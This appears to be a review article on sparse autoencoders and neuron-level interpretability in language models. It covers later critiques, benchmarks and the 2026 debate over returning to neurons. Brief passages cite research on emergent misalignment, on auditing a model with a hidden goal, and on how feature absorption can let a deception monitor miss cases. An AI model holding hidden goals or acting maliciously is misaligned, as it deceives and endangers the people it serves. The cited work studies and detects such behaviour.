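Bricken and colleagues' best evidence for that claim came from a second transformer, which they trained on the same data from a different random seed. They matched each latent with the most similar one from the second network, and the median correlation between activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore not arbitrary, but some of the agreement could come from the text that both networks learned from.

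Other results made it harder to say which latents were the true ones. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 latents had three for base64, covering letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would list an ideal set of features in full, and that smaller ones summarise that set. Cunningham and colleagues had looked for a natural stopping point as they varied the sparsity penalty, but found only a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

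Neel Nanda replicated the core results on another one-layer model and described the work in a comment published with the Anthropic paper. More than half of the latents in his replication were hardly ever active, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar group and thought that autoencoder training had produced it. Nanda found the same direction with different random seeds, which suggested that it was a real property of the model, but he could not work out what it meant.

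It was also unclear whether the method would work on large models. The following May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Sharkey, who had supervised the Pythia work, expected sparse autoencoders to become central to the field but doubted that they find the features that matter most to how a network functions. In a later comment on the interim report, he wrote that latents are directions that can be separated in the activations, but that they don't necessarily match the network's own divisions and are probably too fine-grained.

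## What later tests showed about sparse autoencoder features

Sharkey's doubt about whether latents match the features a network itself uses was hard to settle in 2023 because nobody had a list of a real network's features to compare them with. Researchers have since tested this indirectly by training autoencoders on untrained networks, freezing parts of an autoencoder at random values, comparing autoencoders from separate training runs, and measuring latents against simpler tools on practical tasks.

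Most of these tests used newer autoencoder designs than those of 2022 and 2023, so a newer design's failure does not automatically count against the early ones. The early autoencoders combined a ReLU with a penalty on total activation. Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps only the k latents with the highest scores on each token, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

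### Interpretable latents from random networks

If a high interpretability score shows that a network has learned a concept, autoencoders trained on a network with random weights should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version of the study had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

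- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with random numbers in every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the original matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained embedding and output tables
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of token embeddings, so that a word never looked the same twice

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then read texts with some tokens highlighted and used a latent's description to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. Random guessing scores 0.5.

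In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. This is probably because text has a lot of structure before any network processes it. Each token has its own embedding, and random layers largely preserve the differences between embeddings. An autoencoder can therefore find easily described latents for single tokens even in a network that has learned nothing.

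Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if the latents there responded to something more abstract than single words, but it did not grow in the random versions. The interpretability score does not capture this difference between trained and random networks.

This result weakens the 2023 papers less than it weakens later work on large models. In Pythia-70M, one of the two models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed only as model size increased. Bricken and colleagues had also compared their network with a control that had shuffled weights, and the real network scored higher once they excluded latents for single tokens.

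Language may also be an unusually easy case. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Rare words often correspond to distinct concepts, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be as easy to identify from the list of moves.

### Autoencoders with random parts

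Conjecture's 2022 synthetic test was fairly easy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each data point. They tested four newer sparse autoencoder designs and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so recovery was possible. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features, where a feature counted as found if its cosine similarity was above 0.8.

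The researchers then varied how common the features were, from about one data point in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. With this range of frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

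For real networks, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent adds a random direction that never changes. The encoder can still learn when the latent should be active.
- In the frozen-encoder version, a random direction determines which tokens activate each latent. Training still sets the latent's threshold and the direction it adds.
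- In the soft-frozen version, the directions that latents add start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The autoencoders were scored on four measures: explained variance, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The first two are familiar from earlier work. Sparse probing measures how well individual latents pick out a known concept, such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

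| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each of the three versions still learns part of the autoencoder, so none is entirely random. The soft-frozen version can learn the most. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A good score for the soft-frozen version therefore doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

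The frozen-encoder result is harder to explain because it seems to conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' earlier finding that, in early layers, random directions were much harder to interpret than latents. The learned threshold may account for the difference. It keeps a frozen-encoder latent inactive on most tokens, and the few tokens that activate it are likely to resemble one another.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though it may have found some. Their causal editing result also bears on the 2023 claim by Cunningham and colleagues that latents give finer control than earlier decompositions. The 2023 comparison with principal components still stands for the task it used. But if an autoencoder with random parts can edit a model as precisely as a trained one, precise editing is not evidence that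 the trained one found the network's own features.

Unlike the synthetic tests, the tests on real models included the early ReLU design. Soft-frozen versions of newer designs explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder, which suggests that much of the later progress in reconstruction came from better ways of choosing the active latents.

### Different runs, different latents

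If an autoencoder discovers a list of features that exists in the network, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that such runs often produce different lists. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent were shared between runs.

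The early ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent between runs than the later TopK ones. This fits the fairly good agreement that Bricken and colleagues found between two separately trained transformers, although the two studies measured agreement differently.

Part of the disagreement may come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with versions trained on 500 million, pairing each latent with one counterpart to maximize total similarity. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, strict matches with the 500-million version rose from 2 percent with 5 million vectors to 29 percent with 50 million.

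Most practical scores had barely changed over the same range. Reconstruction with 5 million vectors was only modestly worse, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. These scores alone suggested that the small autoencoder was nearly finished, although almost none of its latents strictly matched those of the large one. Cunningham and colleagues trained on at most 50 million vectors, so more data might have changed many of their latents too. But their autoencoders were smaller, and Ghosh and colleagues did not repeat Cunningham and colleagues' runs.

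Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the directions of the two autoencoders converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that only one set of directions minimises the loss. If several sets minimise it, no amount of data will make separate runs agree.

Other work suggests this is partly what happens. According to Ghosh and colleagues' review, Michael Lan and co-authors found that the spaces spanned by latents are similar even across different language models, while Gerasimov and others found that the unstable latents cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs. The subspaces would then be a property of the network, and the individual latents partly a product of the autoencoder. The unstable latents also contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, so finding different ones in another run has little effect on either.

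### Latents that split and latents with gaps

Bricken and colleagues' three base64 latents had already shown that a larger autoencoder can split one latent into several. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey and Nanda, asked whether this splitting eventually stops.

Researchers moved latents from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so it had missed information. Others mostly repeated in finer detail what it already had. The researchers also trained a new autoencoder on the directions an existing one had learned. It rebuilt a latent for "Einstein" from more general parts, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Some latents in a larger autoencoder are therefore combinations listed separately because they occur often, so increasing an autoencoder's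 size does not simply bring it closer to the smallest units.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. The paper tests whether latents track the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A different latent, for the word "short", encoded the S instead.

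This happens because the early loss function includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose the model's vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Because "short" always starts with S, a single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty by about 30 percent. The autoencoder keeps the general "starts with S" latent for other S words, but that latent doesn't activate on "short".

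Chanin and colleagues mainly tested newer autoencoders, but this calculation uses the 2023 penalty, so there is no reason to expect the early ones to avoid absorption. Absorption is a particular problem for safety work because someone using a latent to watch for deception could see it respond correctly to hundreds of examples and never learn that it misses one common kind of deception.

A latent can also stop being active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and varied k, the number of latents that can be active at once. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the average chance that a rare latent stayed active from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. Common latents were much more stable.

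A higher k lets in many latents whose scores are close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them out. This explanation depends on TopK's fixed cutoff, which the 2023 autoencoders did not have. A modified training objective raised the figure for rare latents by 8.83 percentage points. Some of these latents may track wording rather than meaning, in which case they should change when the wording does.

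Autoencoders also leave things out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much worse a model performs when one of the best autoencoders of the time is inserted into its residual stream. The model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This is easy to miss when the change in loss is small, because a rise from 1.5 to 2 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5. In Cunningham and colleagues' Pythia-70M example, the loss had risen from 3.2 to 3.7.

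*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) also challenged the assumption that features are directions. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. An autoencoder's decoder cannot represent these effects, because in the decoder a larger activation means more of the same feature and a sum means both features together. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how often a model uses its own activations like this.

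Later tests overturned the strong reading of the 2023 results, that a trained autoencoder recovers the network's own features one by one. Latents still plausibly describe real structure in the activations, with boundaries that depend on the autoencoder's size, design and random initialization.

### Tasks with a known target

Sparse autoencoders could be useful even if they don't find the right units, so several groups compared their latents with simpler methods on practical tasks. The results were mostly discouraging.

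In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 classification datasets. They used difficult conditions, such as few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data, because a short list of meaningful sparse autoencoder latents might help most in those cases. Probes built on latents sometimes did best on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary probes, and choosing the best method for each dataset before testing, did not consistently improve results.

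Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that tests steering by requiring a method to make a Gemma model bring a given concept into its answers while still following instructions fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoders were not competitive. They also did worse than other methods at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The concepts came from published descriptions of autoencoder latents, which should if anything have helped the autoencoders.

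The choice of latents partly explains why sparse autoencoders steered poorly in AxBench. AxBench chose latents by their descriptions, which usually come from the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguished latents that respond to a concept from latents that make the model produce it. After they discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

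Google DeepMind's interpretability team had trained and released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, so it had more reason than most to want them to perform well. The team's *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not seen in training. Probes that used autoencoder latents generalised worse, and training the autoencoder on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority.

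Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction, but for different stated reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had shifted away from trying to completely decompose models and towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a worry that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. This change of priorities doesn't imply that the team considers decomposition a failure.

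These comparisons all used later autoencoders, many of them JumpReLU, so they don't directly test the 2023 ones, though the older designs are unlikely to do better.

### Concepts nobody has thought of

All these tasks begin with a concept someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that such tasks are the wrong test of sparse autoencoders. To train a probe for harmful intent, a researcher needs examples labelled as harmful. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can propose a concept the researcher would not have thought to label.

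This argument is good and answers some of the earlier criticism. If a researcher uses a latent to form the hypothesis that a certain phrase predicts which headlines people click on, they can test it on new headlines, and it doesn't matter whether another training run would have found the same latent. It is a more serious problem when a latent misses common cases of a concept, because the concept can then look rarer or less important than it is.

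In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They compared sparse autoencoder latents before and after this training and found a "toxic persona" latent that strongly controlled the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a secret goal. Three teams found the goal, using methods that included autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The second result is weaker evidence for autoencoders, because the teams also had other tools and might have succeeded with those alone.

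Sparse autoencoders also have competitors as discovery tools. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder latents could reveal poor labels and misleading patterns in datasets, but that simple methods without an autoencoder could do much the same. Since late 2026, the model's own neurons have been another candidate for finding unexpected concepts, and they require no extra training.

### The case for going back to neurons

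Bricken and colleagues started from the premise that a neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, and their blind scoring seemed to confirm it. If that premise is wrong for modern models, researchers lose one of their main reasons for training autoencoders.

The first strong challenge of 2026 came in January, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents for tracing how a model produces an output. They built a method for finding causal circuits directly from neurons.

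The argument reached a much wider audience in October, when Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected the evidence that had persuaded many researchers, including Cammarata, that neurons are tangled. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped publish the best-known example, the Inception v1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

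Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to growth during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step followed sensibly from the last, though the combination might look random to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. The figures also depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata describes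 the audits as preliminary and warns against treating the 90 percent as precise.

Bricken and colleagues had judged neurons on weak activations as well as strong ones, so part of the disagreement is about whether weak activations matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from Goodfire, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

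The Goodfire researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested what the descriptions could predict:

- A judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- Activations simulated from a description repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

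The repair test is the most informative of the three because it requires the right activation on each token and measures the effect on the model. Distinguishing the passages that most activate a neuron from random ones is easier, and results from random networks show that a score of that sort proves little by itself. However, the repair test applies only where activations are strong, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

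### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Later in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector, so it always adds a positive or negative amount of the same direction.

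One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking software John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics if you look only at its inputs, and an automated description based on the texts that activate it didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact.

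The 1 percent figure and the 2023 scores are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, as Bricken and colleagues found, and still make a clear contribution in each case. That contribution is probably the more useful measure for explaining why a model gave an answer. The John neuron would still be a poor choice for detecting a single topic.

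The practical results for neurons look much like those for autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Peng and colleagues had claimed this last kind of discovery as the strength of autoencoders.

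### Objections to the return

A network can be too complicated to read even if each of its neurons has only one job. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's limit of 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or about 4,600 per layer in the largest model, because larger models have many more neurons.

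Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, by comparison, had between 80 and 320 active latents at the layer they studied. The comparison overstates the autoencoders' advantage, because they read a different part of the network and lose more of the model's performance. But it does show their purpose, which was to describe each token with fewer active units than neurons need, though the description is incomplete and less faithful than the one neurons give.

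The same post questions how far Goodfire's result depends on its choice of model. Goodfire's test left out one group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent, although 12 percent were enough if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model sends similar tokens to the same group. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90 percent of poles have one job.

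Other researchers were blunter about Cammarata's essay. According to a summary in *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, also disputes Cammarata's claim. Hilton's objection and Cammarata's claim could both be true, since researchers could label a model's parts without understanding how they work together.

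Not everyone at Anthropic has given up the older view that neurons are polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson still treated them that way in August 2026 in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 network also had only one layer, and nobody in the 2026 debate has shown that its neurons were monosemantic. The new evidence comes mainly from much larger models, which have more neurons available to represent features and often use gated neurons of a kind the 2023 network lacked.

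Even if neurons are clean, there would still be a case for using autoencoders in some parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a trained model to compress many features into the residual stream but not into its MLP neurons, partly because superposition in both places would create too much interference. On this view, the return to neurons weakens the reason Bricken and colleagues gave for decomposing an MLP layer. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, which has no neurons to analyze instead.
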